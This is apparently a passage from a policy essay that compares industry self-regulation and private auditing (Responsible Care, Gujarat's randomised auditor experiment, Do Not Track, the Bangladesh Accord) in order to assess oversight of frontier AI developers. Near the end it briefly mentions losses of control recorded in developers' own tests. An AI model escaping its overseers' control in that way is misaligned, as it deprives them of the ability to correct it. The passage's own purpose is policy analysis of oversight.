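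Neither the experts who drafted the code nor CEN, which writes the standard, can punish a company for a breach, so any penalty is imposed under the Act. The standard gives companies firmer protection than the code, because the Commission is freer to disagree with a company that followed the code. That freedom is probably worth keeping for models that change every few months.

The AI Office will have to revise the code as models change, and it could fix some of these problems without new legislation. It could publish each company's comments beside the relevant clause, with the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Companies would want to remove trade secrets first, but some comments, such as a request to take discrimination off a list, contain none. The Office could also let a few outside experts attend the providers' workshops.

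## What joint standards and private audits achieved in other industries

The code of practice and EN 18286 are too new for anyone to know whether they change what companies do, and people couldn't tell that from even a perfectly open drafting process. Other industries have used joint standards and private auditors for decades, and researchers have measured the results in a few of them.

### Responsible Care and pollution

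In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning.

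The codes required companies to set up procedures but did not specify what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for an ongoing reduction in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox published their paper in 2000.

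King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Federal rules required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so data were available for both members and non-members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. A paint factory with 200 workers would score badly if it released more than paint factories of that size usually did. They tracked how quickly these scores improved.

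Members were dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly, falling behind non-members by about 0.045 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores varied) each year. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, a stricter method that relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

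King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of reduction increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so many members could truthfully have advertised large reductions, and the programme would have seemed to be working well to anyone who didn't compare them with non-members.

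The study relied on emissions that the plants reported themselves, so members would have looked dirtier than they were if they counted more carefully than other companies. But later figures are worse for the programme. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically similar plants outside it.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why such programmes struggle. Companies with poor records have a strong reason to join because they gain the most from the respectability of membership. Outsiders can't easily see whether a member is making an effort. A disaster also hurts the reputation of every company in the industry, so each one is tempted to let the others pay for preventing it.

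### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers had to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between members and non-members. Their main method used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some companies more likely to join but, they assumed, didn't directly affect accidents at their plants. By this method, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

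The larger figure depends heavily on the assumption behind it. A company that regulators are already watching over pollution may become more careful about explosions too, and the programme's estimated effect would then include some of the regulators' work. Still, both estimates are in the programme's favour. Members might plausibly prevent accidents without cutting pollution any faster, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from a steady leak. Similarly, AI companies did best on the 2023 promises that helped them sell their products.

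The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. Companies got this benefit whether or not they were cutting pollution, though outsiders may have been right to worry less if accidents had become rarer.

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed well-informed outsiders who could impose sanctions. In 2002 the programme's defenders pointed out that the association had replaced the old codes with a management system and added outside verification for security (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

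Certification doesn't seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King said a federal report had judged that his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". The two studies don't rule out a small effect, but they make that judgement hard to accept.

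The certifiers checked management systems, which may explain the disappointing result. A management system is a set of procedures, and a plant can follow them faithfully while releasing as much pollution as before. EN 18286, also a management system standard, has the same limitation.

### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The strongest evidence on private auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, its most polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The auditors sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

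The rules for auditors were strict. Each audit team needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. An audit typically cost about $480, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples properly, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

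For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They included all 473 eligible plants around two of the state's largest cities and randomly assigned 233 to the new rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
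| Who paid | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, $900 on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that could affect the auditor | One in five readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A higher fee for accurate auditors, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Staff from independent engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, usually within about two weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also measured pollution at some plants under the usual audit system, without warning the auditors.

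The most striking results were for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors' figures for dust and soot still clustered below the limit more than the colleges' did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

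The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the plants under it polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

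Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the new system mattered most, because they introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't help much, since a plant could still pay the auditor on the side, and repeat checks are weak if an auditor needs a reputation for leniency to be hired again. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The researchers raised the money for the new system themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a charge to fund it. Under both systems, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year.

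Proposals for licensed AI auditors often rely on the threat of revoking their licences. Gujarat's old system included that threat, but it wasn't enough while plants chose their auditors and nobody regularly repeated the auditors' measurements.

### Forty multi-stakeholder schemes

Unlike Responsible Care, many international schemes give people outside the industry a formal role in writing the rules. The nonprofit Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity (MSI Integrity) studied these schemes for a decade. It built a database of them with Duke University and reported on their governance, accountability and complaint procedures in *The New Regulators?* (2017).

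MSI Integrity published its final conclusions three years later. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 schemes, each of which had a governing body drawn from several groups, wrote international standards that affected human rights, and had some way of assuring the public that members complied. The review examined what each scheme's standards covered, how it checked compliance, and what someone harmed by a breach could do about it. It also looked for evidence that the schemes had improved people's lives.

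MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multi-stakeholder initiatives "has failed", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020). In its view, these initiatives could help companies and their critics learn from one another and build trust, but they didn't reliably hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or give victims a remedy. MSI Integrity called for more effective public regulation.

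The review can't show how the same companies would have behaved without the schemes, since it had no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. Some schemes may have prevented abuses. This limitation matters less for the criticism about remedies. If a scheme can't order a company to compensate an injured worker, she depends on the company's goodwill or has to go to court, even if many groups helped write the standard.

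### Why the web never got a Do Not Track standard

Advertising networks track people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them. Browser makers designed a Do Not Track signal to let users ask the networks to stop. By 2013 every major browser offered it, but Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the networks were free to ignore it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, had set up a working group in 2011 to agree on how companies should respond. Its members included advertisers, privacy campaigners and computer scientists. W3C rules required them to decide by consensus where possible.

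Sending the signal was technically simple, but the two sides disagreed about what tracking meant. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an advertising trade body, proposed that companies keep less detail about the pages a person visited. They could still have collected and used information about her general interests, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). If someone with the signal switched on read ten pages about hotels in Lisbon, an advertiser might have had to delete the addresses of those pages, but it could still have recorded her interest in travel and shown her advertisements for flights.

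The group's chairs rejected the proposal in July 2013 because it conflicted with the group's purpose and most members' views, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Ad Industry Hints It Will Ignore W3C's Do-Not-Track Recommendation*. By then the group had met in person eight times and exchanged thousands of emails. Two months later the Digital Advertising Alliance left, calling the group "a forum that has failed", according to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative*.

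The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also stopped believing that the working group would produce a standard it could support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When the W3C asked members whether to continue, 43 replied and 66 didn't. Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* reports that a small majority of those who replied wanted to continue in some form, but nearly half had no confidence in the process. The working group closed on 17 January 2019, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*.

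The campaigners had influence, since the chairs sided with them against the advertisers on the most important question. But without a standard the advertisers could keep tracking people, so they lost little by walking out. They were also under no pressure from a legal deadline, unlike the companies helping to write the European AI standards.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands had been auditing their suppliers for years. James, Miles and colleagues (2018), who studied what followed the collapse, note that research on such private inspections had produced mixed results.

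The brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which independent engineers inspected the factories. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that signed as a witness, says that most of the factories had never had a visit from a qualified building safety engineer. It is not a neutral source, but the early results fit its account. The first inspections of 1,106 factories found about 80,000 safety problems, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*.

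The Accord published each inspection report online, so workers and buyers could see what was wrong. Brands that had signed had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make the repairs. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could take the brand to a private arbitrator, whose ruling was binding. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, attributes the safety improvements to these duties and to the real power that workers' representatives had in running the Accord.

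Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win* describes arbitration complaints by two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, against two fashion brands. A tribunal in The Hague ruled unanimously that the cases could go ahead. Workers could also complain confidentially to the Accord about dangerous conditions. A report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* found that this procedure led to repairs and protected workers from retaliation.

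By 30 September 2026 the successor agreement covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord. Inspectors had recorded almost 300,000 safety problems, and factories had on average completed 81 per cent of the required repairs. These are the organisation's own figures, and they measure repairs rather than deaths prevented, which are harder to estimate. The International Accord changed how it calculates the completion rate in January 2026, so the 81 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

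The evidence that the Accord changed factory owners' conduct is fairly good. It gave them a strong reason to make repairs, and many of the repairs fixed dangers that earlier audits had missed. Nobody can measure its effect precisely, because factories were not randomly assigned to it and some owners would have improved their buildings after such a disaster anyway.

The Accord also had limits. As many as 3,000 subcontracting factories may have been outside any such programme because they had no direct dealings with the big Western brands, according to a report by NYU. The brands had promised to make sure money was available for repairs, but factory managers interviewed for an LSE article complained that they had to pay for costly improvements themselves, and none had received a loan or other help. Bangladesh's government later went to the country's Supreme Court to stop the Accord from operating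 there, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government's Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord's Work* (2019). A national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now carries out the inspections.

### Which conditions recur

| | Responsible Care | Gujarat's new audits | Do Not Track | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Chemical companies | The state and its courts | Advertisers, campaigners and engineers, by consensus | Brands and unions |
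| Who paid for checks | Members checked themselves until outside certification | A central fund | There were no checks | The brands |
| What the public could see | Plants' emissions, under federal rules | Little, since reports went to the regulator | Most of the discussion | A report on each factory |
| Who could punish | The association, by expulsion | The regulator | Nobody | Brands could drop factories, and arbitrators could rule against brands |
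| Result | Probably fewer accidents, but no faster fall in pollution | More honest reports and less pollution | No agreed standard | Widespread repairs |

Conduct changed most clearly in Gujarat and Bangladesh, where qualified people inspected the hazard itself. Responsible Care's certifiers looked at management systems instead. Inspected companies in both places also couldn't replace a strict inspector with a more lenient one. In Bangladesh, the brands paid for inspections of factories they didn't own, so the inspectors didn't depend on the factories for their fees. Under the White House accord, each AI developer still picks and pays its own auditor.

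In both cases, someone outside the inspected company could also seriously hurt its business. In Gujarat this was the state. In Bangladesh it was mainly the brands that bought from the factories, under a contract they couldn't easily ignore. The Bangladesh Accord fails the first of the five questions, because neither the unions nor the arbitrators are a public body. It does well on the last, and its penalties are more effective than those of many public regulators, because a factory could not stop brands from leaving and a brand could not ignore a tribunal's ruling.

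Having a say in writing the rules seems to matter less than one might expect. Privacy campaigners helped run the Do Not Track discussions, which produced no standard. The Gujarat experiment reduced pollution from factories even though people living nearby had no formal role in it. In Bangladesh, the unions could start a case against a brand as well as vote. Publishing information wasn't enough alone. Responsible Care's members polluted under some of the best disclosure rules of the time, although without those rules King and Lenox couldn't have discovered how little the programme achieved.

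Four cases can't prove a general rule, and Responsible Care's apparent success in reducing accidents is an exception to the pattern. It suggests that companies can improve without outside enforcement when they would bear much of the harm themselves, but break-ins like the one at Hugging Face mostly harm others.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI has far fewer companies. Gujarat's regulator could cut off one textile plant without causing a cloth shortage, and a clothing brand could move its orders to another factory. Withdrawing a leading AI model would disrupt millions of customers who had done nothing wrong, so a regulator might hesitate. Assigning auditors at random also worked partly because there were 42 audit firms in the first year. With only a few qualified AI evaluators, a developer could get to know all of them and might offer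 any of them future work.

A small industry can also be easier to supervise. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much harder, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

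AI also changes faster than factories, so a test of a model's hacking skills may be out of date within months, while a limit on soot can stay in force for years. Do Not Track's working group lasted more than seven years, longer than ChatGPT had been on the market by 2026. But repeat checks may be easier for AI in one respect. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings. If a developer keeps an exact copy of a model, a second evaluator can test it weeks later with the same tools and safeguards.

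For that to work, the developer has to give the second evaluator access. An inspector can put a probe in a chimney and an engineer can see a cracked column, but an outsider can't examine a model on a private company's servers without the company's permission. Researchers also have nothing like the federal emissions data that let King and Lenox compare members with non-members. They wrote that a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many industries, and frontier AI currently seems to be one of them. Publishing findings is also riskier than it is for factory inspections, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A regulator could avoid much of this risk by receiving the details immediately and publishing them after the developer had fixed the problem.

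Safety programmes are hardest to evaluate when the disasters they aim to prevent are rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed data on almost 3,000 plants over 14 years to estimate an effect on accidents. If a safety programme for ten frontier developers prevented accidents at the same rate per company as Responsible Care did per plant, it would prevent about one accident every 15 years on the smaller estimate and about one every three years on the larger. A few years of accident records would not be enough to show whether the programme worked.

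Counts of smaller failures, such as the losses of control that OpenAI recorded in its own tests, would be more informative if a regulator adjusted for how much testing each developer did. Fewer small failures wouldn't prove that a catastrophe had become less likely, since the two may have different causes. The count would also depend on how hard the developer had looked, so someone else would have to search a random sample of the same logs, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.
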